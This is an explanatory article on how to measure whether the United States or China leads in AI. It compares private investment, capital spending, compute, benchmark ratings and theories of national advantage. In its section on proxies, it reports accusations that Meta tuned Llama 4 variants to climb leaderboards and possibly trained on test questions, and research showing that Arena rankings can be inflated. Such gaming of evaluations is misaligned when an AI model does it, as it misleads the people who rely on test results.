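# Measuring which country leads in AI when investment, compute and capability disagree

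## What it would mean for a country to be ahead in AI

A country can lead in artificial intelligence (AI) by building the most capable AI systems, having the most resources to build them, or benefiting the most from using them. Politicians, investors and forecasters often compare countries on AI, usually the United States and China, which together produced most of the world's notable AI models in 2025. Nobody can measure leadership directly, so they have to choose something countable, such as dollars, chips, test scores or patents, and that choice largely determines which country ranks first.

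How far ahead a country is in AI depends on what is measured. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23.1 times the $12.4 billion that went into Chinese ones. These figures include venture capital and similar deals but not state money. Yet the report also found that in March 2026 the best American AI model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images. The 2.7% is the difference between the two models' ratings on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

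Stanford HAI's own summary, Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), puts the second figure under the heading "The Lead Evaporates". The Next Web's headline for *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) combined the two figures, adding that China had done so while spending 23 times less, which treats private investment as if it were all spending. On their own, the two figures don't show that the American lead is enormous, that it has vanished, or that Chinese laboratories get twenty times more out of each dollar. They measure different stages of a long process, and both depend on decisions about what to count and which country to credit it to.

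### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Inputs are the money, people, electricity and compute that a country puts into AI. Compute is the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Outputs are the models, papers and patents that laboratories produce. Outcomes are what happens when people use those outputs, including how many people use them, how much they pay, and whether factories or armies get better at their work.

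The United States is far ahead on two inputs, private investment and data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though it counts small and giant facilities alike. The order is less clear on outputs. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, according to a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, but 39% had no identifiable country. American institutions contributed to 46 of that year's hundred most-cited AI papers, and Chinese institutions to 41.

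Ranking countries by outcomes changes the order again. The United States ranks 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, though industrial robots don't necessarily use AI. The meaning of "use" is also unsettled. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that measures of digital capability rest on contradictory theories of how a technology spreads. America's strong cloud computing may widen access to AI, but people with access may not use it.

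The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Laboratories do not release everything they build, so outsiders can compare only the public frontier, the most capable models already released. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of competition mathematics problems, used to compare models. Arena fits this definition only loosely, because its visitors bring their own questions.

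Which measure matters depends on what one thinks the contest is about. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher interviewed for *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), named several goals that companies and governments might be racing towards, such as spreading AI through the economy, building robots, or creating human-like general intelligence. Heim thought the United States was clearly ahead on most metrics, but cautioned that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

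### Why inputs and outputs come apart

Investment in AI takes years to produce a model. Investors pay a company, the company orders chips, and the chips must be installed in a building with enough electricity before training can start. In September 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, signed a $300 billion, five-year contract with the cloud company Oracle for computing capacity that begins in 2027. Stargate, a data-centre venture that OpenAI announced with Oracle and others in January 2025, plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. Neither could do much to raise an American model's rating in March 2026.

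Cuts in access to chips also take time to affect capability. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that in December 2026 three of China's largest internet companies were revising their spending plans after Washington tightened remote access to the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer. Any effect on Chinese models will take time to show up on leaderboards.

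Even without the delay, output would not rise in proportion to input, partly because compute has steeply diminishing returns on test scores. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats the error rate on a benchmark as roughly proportional to C raised to the power −α, where C is training compute and α is a constant. On the scaling estimates it uses, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, which puts α near 0.15. A developer with 23 times its rival's compute would then have an error rate of about 6% where the rival's was 10%, and so score 94 where the rival scored 90. Investment is not training compute, so this calculation cannot reproduce the 2.7%, but it makes it much less surprising that a large multiple in input goes with a difference of a few points in output.

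Whether a lead lasts can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays flat, while both gain from better chips and algorithms. On any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of tasks a model gets right, the gap between them must eventually shrink to zero, because the leader's score cannot rise past the ceiling. On a score without a ceiling, under mild conditions on the curve, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise the gap lasts and may widen.

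Their example is two software engineers who both work with AI. One checks the model's code every few hours and wants each batch to be correct. This engineer will notice less and less difference between the expensive model and the cheap one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs and will keep noticing a difference. The gap between the models can therefore close for the first engineer while remaining open for the second.

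Skill also affects how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on carefully selected text with duplicates removed. It scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition exam, while Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 92.7% with nearly 90 times as many parameters. Stanford HAI calls the two comparable, which is generous, but the gap in scores is small relative to the difference in size. Chinese companies have also worked on efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Alibaba stores its models' numbers at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need without loss of performance.

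Developers can also train a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation. Heim told Ostrovsky that without it he would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models. If he is right, American companies' spending has helped improve Chinese models, so dividing each country's results by its own budget makes little sense.

### How a proxy fails

Every number so far is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people can't measure. Private investment stands in for the resources behind a country's AI, and an Arena rating stands in for a model's capability. A proxy can fail in three ways: it can leave something out, be counted inconsistently, or become a target.

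The 23-to-1 ratio is well known to leave out China's government guidance funds, state-initiated funds that take stakes in companies in favoured industries. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That sum covers 24 years, so it cannot be compared directly with one year's $12.4 billion, but it is too large to ignore. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a similar criticism of the American debate as a whole. It argues that the focus on semiconductors, frontier models and cloud services emphasises areas where the United States is strong and obscures others, such as raw materials and the devices that will run AI, where China could do well.

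Counting methods differ between countries even within a single dataset. Stanford HAI locates AI projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by their internet addresses, except in China and Hong Kong. So many people there use software that disguises their location that this method misplaced projects, so Stanford HAI now uses the locations users give in their profiles. Chinese developers also often use domestic sites such as Gitee, which the data do not cover. China's 11% share of the better-known projects is therefore probably too low, but we can't tell by how much from GitHub alone.

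Estimates of compute capacity disagree even about which country leads. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, cite a market researcher's estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) includes figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, that give China 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The two estimates almost certainly measure different quantities. Researchers sometimes decline to rank countries when sources differ in this way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, keeps national estimates of the AI workforce separate because the sources define AI jobs differently.

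The remaining failure follows Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2025 critics accused Meta of tuning special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, and of possibly training it on test questions; Meta disputed this. Stanford HAI also describes an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers distort Arena's rankings when they can test variants privately, and showed that training on Arena-style conversations raises scores on Arena-style tests. Part of any Arena lead may therefore come from training for Arena. This evidence doesn't show which country's models gain more from such training, so the true gap could as easily be wider than 2.7% as narrower.

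### Which country a thing counts for

Saying that America leads China also requires a rule for what counts as American. Three rules are in use, based on where a thing is, who owns it, and who uses it. Richardson and colleagues describe the legal version for data centres, in which the governments of the country where the building stands, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over the same machines.

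A count of the chips inside China misses the servers that Chinese firms have in Malaysia, which are Malaysian compute if classified by location. Chinese internet companies have been building data centres in Southeast Asia for two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, and Malaysia has drawn both American and Chinese technology giants, as Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*. Washington no longer relies on location alone, and its new curbs also cover remote access. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, describes the risk to Malaysian projects that depend on demand from Chinese firms.

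Ownership matters most when a company's laboratories are abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, so its work is British by location and American by ownership. Stanford HAI counts a model for every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count for several countries. In its tally of organisations, however, it lists DeepMind's research under Google. For 2025 it lists twelve notable models from Google and one from the United Kingdom, so at most one of Google's twelve can have counted as British.

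The rule of use matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. In March 2026 the open-weight model with the highest Arena rating was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a firm in Texas downloads it, trains it further on legal documents and sells the result to American lawyers, the product and its users are American, but the most expensive part of the work happened in China. Both countries have a fair claim to the result, but a table with one row per model can credit only one of them.

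These choices can change the totals substantially. Richardson and colleagues assembled public records of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but 48% by investment value, so counting by operator instead of location would credit the United States with nearly half of this investment rather than none. The shares are rough, because the researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects and used investment value as a stand-in for compute. Even a single site can be hard to assign to one country. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a cluster of American-designed chips in Norway, which the British company Nscale runs for a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

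### Turning the claim into a question

Forecasters face all of these choices at once. The question "Will China lead the United States in AI at the end of 2027?" has no answer until somebody writes its resolution criteria, the rules for settling it on that date. Writing them means operationalising the idea of a lead, or replacing it with a stated measurement, so that people who otherwise disagree would reach the same answer. For instance, the criterion might be that China leads if the top-rated model on Arena comes from a company with its headquarters in China. This criterion measures an output rather than an input or outcome, relies on a proxy that developers have reason to train for, assigns models to countries by ownership, and ignores unreleased models.

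The date of a comparison needs to be chosen as carefully as the measure, because rankings can change within months. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the model rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Whether Kimi K3 counts as a top-five model therefore depends on which month's ranking is used.

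## Theories of which advantage matters

Kimi K3 slipped from third place to ninth in two months. A change that fast could matter a great deal if the benefits of AI go to whoever has the best model at a decisive moment, but the ranking hardly matters if they go to the country whose factories, hospitals and offices make the most of AI.

JPMorgan Chase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American and Chinese governments as betting on different advantages in AI. The American government concentrates on the most advanced chips and models because it expects the best AI to bring a strategic advantage no rival can overcome. The Chinese government concentrates on cheap models, fast adoption at home and exports of Chinese technology to developing countries. Researchers have argued for each approach, and for some views that fit neither, and each position calls for a different way of measuring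 who is ahead.

### Frontier-first

The argument for watching the frontier starts from how fast models improve. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates that models' time horizon on software-engineering tasks doubles about every four months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On that trend, a six-month lag means the leader's time horizon is 2 to the power 6/4, or about 2.8, times the follower's. If the leader's best model can do 17-hour tasks, the follower's can do 6-hour ones. Two years later, the leader's model would handle tasks of about 1,090 hours (half a year of full-time work) and the follower's about 385 hours (ten weeks). The lag would still be six months, but the difference in task length would have grown from 11 hours to about 700.

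Progress may also compound, because better models help researchers build the next ones. When AI automates AI research, people in the field call it recursive self-improvement. A small example is a model writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips calculate efficiently. Good kernels make researchers' experiments faster and cheaper.

This feedback doesn't widen the lag on its own. If each country's rate of progress depends only on how good its own models already are, the follower passes through the same stages at the same speed, six months later, however fast growth becomes. The lag widens only if the leader also has something the follower lacks, such as more chips or a model that it keeps for its own researchers. It narrows if the follower can learn from the leader's models.

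A six-month lead could still be decisive if it gave a country a capability it could use to do something lasting before its rival caught up. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. JPMorgan Chase traces the Biden administration's emphasis on restricting China to the assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first. The nearest real example is Claude Mythos, which the American AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It found software vulnerabilities that the best human experts had missed. JPMorgan Chase thinks such a capability could widen the gap between countries overnight, though it also expects China to develop something comparable. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research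 centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains disagreement over whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands, in which case being first would bring much less advantage.

For a threshold of this kind, the important measure is how long the leader is alone in having the capability, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. The more familiar backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos until 11 months after its release.

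The evidence so far is mixed on whether leads compound. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. The index has a ceiling, but scaling01 found the same pattern for the two fastest Chinese laboratories after correcting for it. Followers may have an easier task because they can see which directions have worked at the frontier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale without a ceiling, the American and Chinese trend lines do not meet.

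There is also doubt about how much research AI can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, distinguish tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written. But compounding requires much less than publishable research, because a model that writes faster kernels already speeds up the people doing the research. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was level with the best American model at writing faster kernels, so this speed-up was available to both countries.

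### Compute-first

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Ostrovsky that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress. Extra training compute raises test scores only slowly, but the number of copies of a model that a country can run grows in proportion to its chips. A country with ten times as many chips as another could therefore put ten times as many AI workers on a problem, even if their models had the same score on every benchmark.

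Model size matters too, because larger models take up more memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that some competing American models have about 1.5 trillion. Going by memory alone, a given stock of chips could run only about half as many copies of Kimi K3 as of one of those models. Leaderboards don't show this difference, which scaling01 argues would matter a great deal in an all-out race or a war.

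The most direct evidence that a lack of chips holds China back comes from Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that bans on chip shipments were. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, likewise told Ostrovsky that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI.

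Six months after Liang's complaint, DeepSeek released R1, which JPMorgan Chase says revealed a far narrower gap than many had expected. If a company short of chips could do that, installed compute looks like a poor predictor of capability. Heim responds that distillation may have given Chinese models some of the benefit of American compute. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the stronger claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That figure is well above the 17.8% that Stanford HAI reports, and a count of papers can't show how any particular model learned. R1 doesn't contradict Heim's more modest claim, and it doesn't show how many copies of a model each country can run.

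Chips also need electricity. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry, told Ostrovsky that energy is the key input in which the United States is least competitive. For now, Chinese developers lack chips more than power, but if they obtain enough chips, China's ready supply of electricity could become an advantage. The compute that predicts later leadership is therefore the compute a country has installed and can power, which a count of chips sold may overstate.

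### Diffusion-first

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have rarely become powerful by being first to invent something. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and combine well with other inventions. Ding argues that a country gains most by spreading such a technology through more industries than its rivals do, because productivity then rises across the whole economy. The conventional view is that countries rise by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries. To spread a technology this widely, Ding argues, a country needs what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that produce many engineers who can fit the technology to their own line of work.

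His case from the second industrial revolution shows that a country can gain power without leading in invention. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States took over economic leadership from Britain. Yet it was "very far from the scientific research frontier", Ding told The Wire China, and Britain and Germany had the advantage in new chemistry. The American strength was in making things from interchangeable parts. New machine tools could shape wood and metal so precisely that any part would fit any product of the same design without being filed by hand. Manufacturers of quite different goods could use the same method. Americans also benefited from chemistry they hadn't pioneered, by applying basic chemical processes in many industries. A ranking of countries by chemical discoveries around 1900 would have put Britain and Germany above the United States, even though the American economy was pulling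 ahead.

Ding tests the conventional view on Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and, by that view, should have overtaken the United States. He argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and more widely through American businesses, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s. David Kang, of the University of Southern California, contests this in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews of the book. He thinks Japan was too small, with about a third of the American population. Ding puts it at about half, and replies that Japan's total output still reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, whereas China's is now around 65%. His reply addresses size but not Kang's other explanation, that Japan grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019 because it avoided economic reforms. A handful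 of historical cases can't easily separate that explanation from Ding's.

Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, finds the theory persuasive about the past but doubts its use for the present, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some early indication, for example by counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also worries about the delay between a technology's spread and its measured productivity gains. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived only in the following decade. If AI follows the same course, a country could be ahead for years before anyone could measure its lead.

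Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI might be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply leaves this question open. Machine tools needed a generation of mechanics, but if AI systems can fit AI to each business, the supply of engineers matters less and the quality and number of models matter more, which makes frontier models and compute important again.

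The theory that diffusion matters most doesn't necessarily favour China, although China's government has embraced it. Ding himself concluded that the United States was better placed to build the skills AI needs, and thought Washington focused too much on stopping innovations from leaking to China. In the Hoover Institution interview *The US-China AI Race* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa also suggests that China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume.

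### Institutions-first

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a better model doesn't by itself bring a treatment to patients sooner. They treat such bottlenecks as things to reform. Their essay doesn't rank countries, but if they are right, the country that adapts its rules and working practices fastest should gain most. One could measure how fast a country adapts by how long it takes to approve a drug trial or license a driverless car.

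Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the use of AI in high-stakes fields trails its invention by decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Critics reply that this holds only for AI that resembles earlier technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Some heads of AI companies expect AI to compress a century of progress into a few years, which would mean overcoming the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think this view often ignores the bottlenecks altogether. Computer simulations might replace part of a drug trial, for instance, but only once regulators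 accept the results. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weakest where nobody has to give permission, since a hacker who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software can exploit it the same day.

### Different goals

Some researchers reject the comparison because it assumes that both countries want the same thing. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In his Brookings essay on China's multiple races, he describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical things such as robots. Chan accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered. Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, takes a similar view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI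 race*, based on research he co-authored, describes how American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

Stated ambitions in China fit this view poorly. The country's 2017 AI strategy set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, which means ranking ahead of other countries, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they are trying to achieve AGI. Chan replies that a few companies' ambitions differ from the priorities of policymakers and of the industry as a whole. Even if he is right about their priorities, China's lack of interest in AGI would not protect it if AGI gave another country a decisive advantage.

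Chorzempa offers a compromise by counting separate races for frontier capabilities, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad. This still compares countries, but without a single overall winner.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Ding's mechanism takes decades, so a forecasting question that closes at the end of 2027 can't test his theory, though its answer could show which country's firms were adopting AI faster by then. The time spans below for the frontier and compute are rough estimates based on the pace of model releases and the time it takes to build data centres. The spans for diffusion and institutions come from the historical cases.

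| Theory | Measure it implies | Time span over which the measure should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-first | Lag in months, especially how long the leader alone has a new capability | Months to about three years |
| Compute-first | Installed compute, with the electricity to run it | About one to five years |
| Diffusion-first | Use of AI across many industries and the number of engineers who can adapt it, then productivity growth | One to several decades |
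| Institutions-first | Time that regulators and organisations take to change, such as the time to approve a drug trial | Several years to decades |
| Different goals | A separate measure for each country's goal, such as the cost of running a model or the use of AI in robots | Set by the goal, such as 2030 in China's 2017 plan |

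## Investment figures and the state money they miss

Money pays for the chips, engineers and electricity behind the advantages in these theories, though none of them treats money as an advantage in itself. The 23-to-1 ratio leaves out state money. It also leaves out what large companies spend from their own funds, which is now much larger than private investment in both countries.

### How Stanford HAI counts private investment

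Stanford HAI gets its figures from Quid, a data company that tracks businesses and their deals. Quid counts a company as an AI company if its description or website contains "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Venture capital and similar financing counts as private investment if the company has raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), which republishes part of the data, describes the $1.5 million as a minimum for a single investment instead. The difference hardly affects the totals, because a few large deals supply most of the money.

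A word search doesn't measure how much of a company's work is AI. If a maker of accounting software raises $50 million and mentions machine learning on its website, all $50 million counts as AI investment. About 42% of the world total for 2025 went to the category that includes AI models and infrastructure, and the rest went to companies in areas such as data management, medicine and self-driving cars. The 23-to-1 ratio is therefore not a comparison of spending on frontier laboratories.

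American companies raised $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, a ratio of about 23, but other figures from the same database give very different ratios. For generative AI alone, American companies raised about 110 times as much as Chinese ones ($163.6 billion against $1.5 billion). Counting newly funded companies instead of dollars gives a ratio of 12 (Quid found 1,953 in the United States and 161 in China). From 2013 to 2025, American companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of less than 6.

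The ratio of 23 is also very recent. Private investment grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 32% in China, which implies a ratio of about 12 in 2024. Much of the jump came from a few very large deals. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round made up 14% of the American total, and without it the ratio would have been about 20.

### What falls outside the count

Quid's series covers only deals involving privately held companies. It excludes companies listed on a stock exchange, companies' internal research, capital spending and public funding, as Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) explains. The series therefore omits Google's spending on its Gemini models and Alibaba's on its Qwen models. ByteDance isn't listed, but the series also omits the servers it buys with its own profits, because those purchases aren't investment deals.

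| Left out of the count | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies' own spending | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance |
| State investment funds | Little that compares with China's | Central and local government guidance funds |
| Bank loans | Loans to data-centre builders | Loans from state-owned banks |
| Subsidies | Grants for chip factories, state tax exemptions for data centres | Local grants and tax breaks, compute vouchers |
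| Public purchases and research grants | Federal contracts and grants | Government purchases and research programmes |

Compute vouchers are subsidies that Chinese local governments use to pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Stanford HAI's investment figures omit these vouchers. They also omit ordinary bank loans, because Stanford HAI's definition of a private deal includes debt only when a company sells it to investors as securities.

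Loans, subsidies and vouchers come from so many banks and local governments that a national total is hard to establish, and the ratios below exclude them. State banks matter more in China, so the omission probably exaggerates the American lead. The size of the exaggeration is unclear because American companies also borrow heavily and collect tax breaks.

### Capital spending by large companies

Capital spending is what a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings and servers. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital spending for the year to total $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. They had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. The expected total is nearly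 three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

The most useful figure for China comes from Rhodium Group, which examined 13 listed companies. ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that Rhodium expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and $193 billion in 2027. The middle of the American range is about 5.3 times the 2026 figure, which fits Rhodium's estimate that China is building AI infrastructure at 15% to 20% of the American level.

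The two totals cover different things. The American one includes all capital spending, and in the third quarter about a third of Amazon's went outside its cloud business. The Chinese one covers only AI infrastructure and leaves out ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts Alibaba's capital spending in a single quarter at 67.7 billion yuan and Tencent's at 52.8 billion, and includes a guess that ByteDance's is at least on Tencent's scale. If ByteDance spent at Tencent's rate for a year, it would add about $31 billion to the Chinese total and cut the ratio to about 4.3. It may be spending more, since it raised its 2026 budget by at least 25%, according to sources cited in Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

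Company accounts are more reliable than a keyword search, but secondary reports of them can be wrong. Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. According to Fitzgerald, Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 114% more than a year before. That implies spending of about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of less than $100 billion, so Stanford HAI's figure is almost certainly too high.

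The accounts also show only part of what companies have promised to spend. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. The other owners' 80% won't appear as Meta's capital spending.

Adding capital spending to private investment could count the same money twice. Stanford HAI notes that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power from cloud companies instead of owning data centres. Anthropic may pay an investor's dollar to Amazon, which may use it to buy a server, so the dollar would appear in both totals. A company's capital spending also includes assets it owns abroad. Microsoft's total will include its $17.5 billion programme in India, which does not add computing power inside the United States.

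Companies in both countries may be unable to keep spending at this level. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more cash than their businesses brought in. In the quarter that 虎嗅网 examined, Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 44.7 billion yuan and Tencent's was negative 13.8 billion.

The strain may be greater in China, where Rhodium estimates that revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks financing will probably constrain China more than chip controls will in the long run. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that money had never been his company's problem, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

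### The study behind the guidance-fund estimate

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts guidance-fund money for AI firms at $184 billion, out of $912 billion across all industries. Government agencies usually run the funds. The money comes from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks, so these figures already include part of what state banks contribute to AI.

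The researchers compiled a list of 1,863 government funds from Zero2IPO and CVSource, two commercial databases of Chinese venture capital. The money was hard to trace because the funds placed 73% of it in other funds. To trace it, the researchers used Tianyancha, a database of official registration records that shows who owns shares in each of about 80 million Chinese businesses. They followed the shareholdings through as many as four layers of funds, stopping whenever they reached a firm that made goods or provided services. This connected more than 90% of the money to 45,419 firms.

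Finally, they searched the firms' registered descriptions for AI terms. About 1.4 million of the 80 million businesses matched, and 9,623 of those had received government money, in more than 20,000 transactions.

Their list of terms is much broader than Quid's. It includes "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a company that installs automatic packing lines could count as an AI firm. Quid's database has only 1,766 newly funded Chinese AI companies for 2013–2025, less than a fifth as many as the funds supported. Part of the gap comes from Quid's $1.5 million threshold and from firms that never raised private money, but the broader definition probably accounts for much of it. The $184 billion therefore almost certainly includes firms that Quid would not call AI companies. It may also leave out some smaller or unsuccessful deals, because Zero2IPO and CVSource rely largely on public and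 self-reported information.

Estimates of guidance-fund money can refer to a fund's target size, the capital it has raised, or the amount it has invested in companies. A city might announce a fund of 10 billion yuan, raise 6 billion from state companies and banks, and have invested 3 billion so far. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. That figure is a target, so it is not comparable with the $12.4 billion that Chinese companies received from private investors that year.

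Beraja and colleagues define their $912 billion figure inconsistently. In their introduction it is the money that the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023, but in their description of the data it is the funds' total capital. If it is capital, some of it may not have reached any firm. The $184 billion figure is more reliable because it comes from transactions with identifiable firms. It is about 20% of $912 billion, although the researchers put AI's share of the investment at 23%. They could not trace all the money to firms, which may explain part of the difference.

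Government funds also spread their money across the country, including poorer provinces with few private investors, and many must invest locally. Before receiving any investment, the AI firms that private funds chose had produced three times as much software as those that government funds chose. The government-backed firms then increased their output faster, by about 500% by the end of 2023, but the private-backed firms still produced more in total.

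These results don't support the idea that the state simply wasted the money. But a count of software products can't show whether any of these firms came close to the frontier. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* concludes that it remains unclear whether the innovation justified the cost.

### Recalculating the ratio

The $184 billion covers 24 years, so it is fairer to convert it into an annual amount before adding it to the $12.4 billion for 2025. The result then depends on the number of years used. Adding the whole $184 billion would cut the ratio to about 1.5.

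The funds invested an average of about $7.7 billion a year from 2000 to 2023. Adding this to private investment gives China a total of $20.1 billion and a ratio of about 14. However, the funds invested little in the early years, and their AI investment has grown steadily since 2015. If they had invested all of the money in the nine years from 2015 to 2023, the average would be about $20.4 billion a year. China's total would then be $32.9 billion, and the ratio would be about 9.

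A third option is to compare totals over many years for both countries. With the whole $184 billion added to Chinese private investment for 2013–2025, the American total is 2.4 times the Chinese total. The periods still don't match, but they mostly overlap, and this comparison avoids setting one unusual American year against a Chinese average.

| Comparison | United States ($bn) | China ($bn) | Ratio |
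|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 |
| The same, with guidance funds spread over 2000–2023 | 285.9 | 20.1 | 14 |
| The same, with guidance funds spread over 2015–2023 | 285.9 | 32.9 | 9 |
| Private investment, 2013–2025 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |
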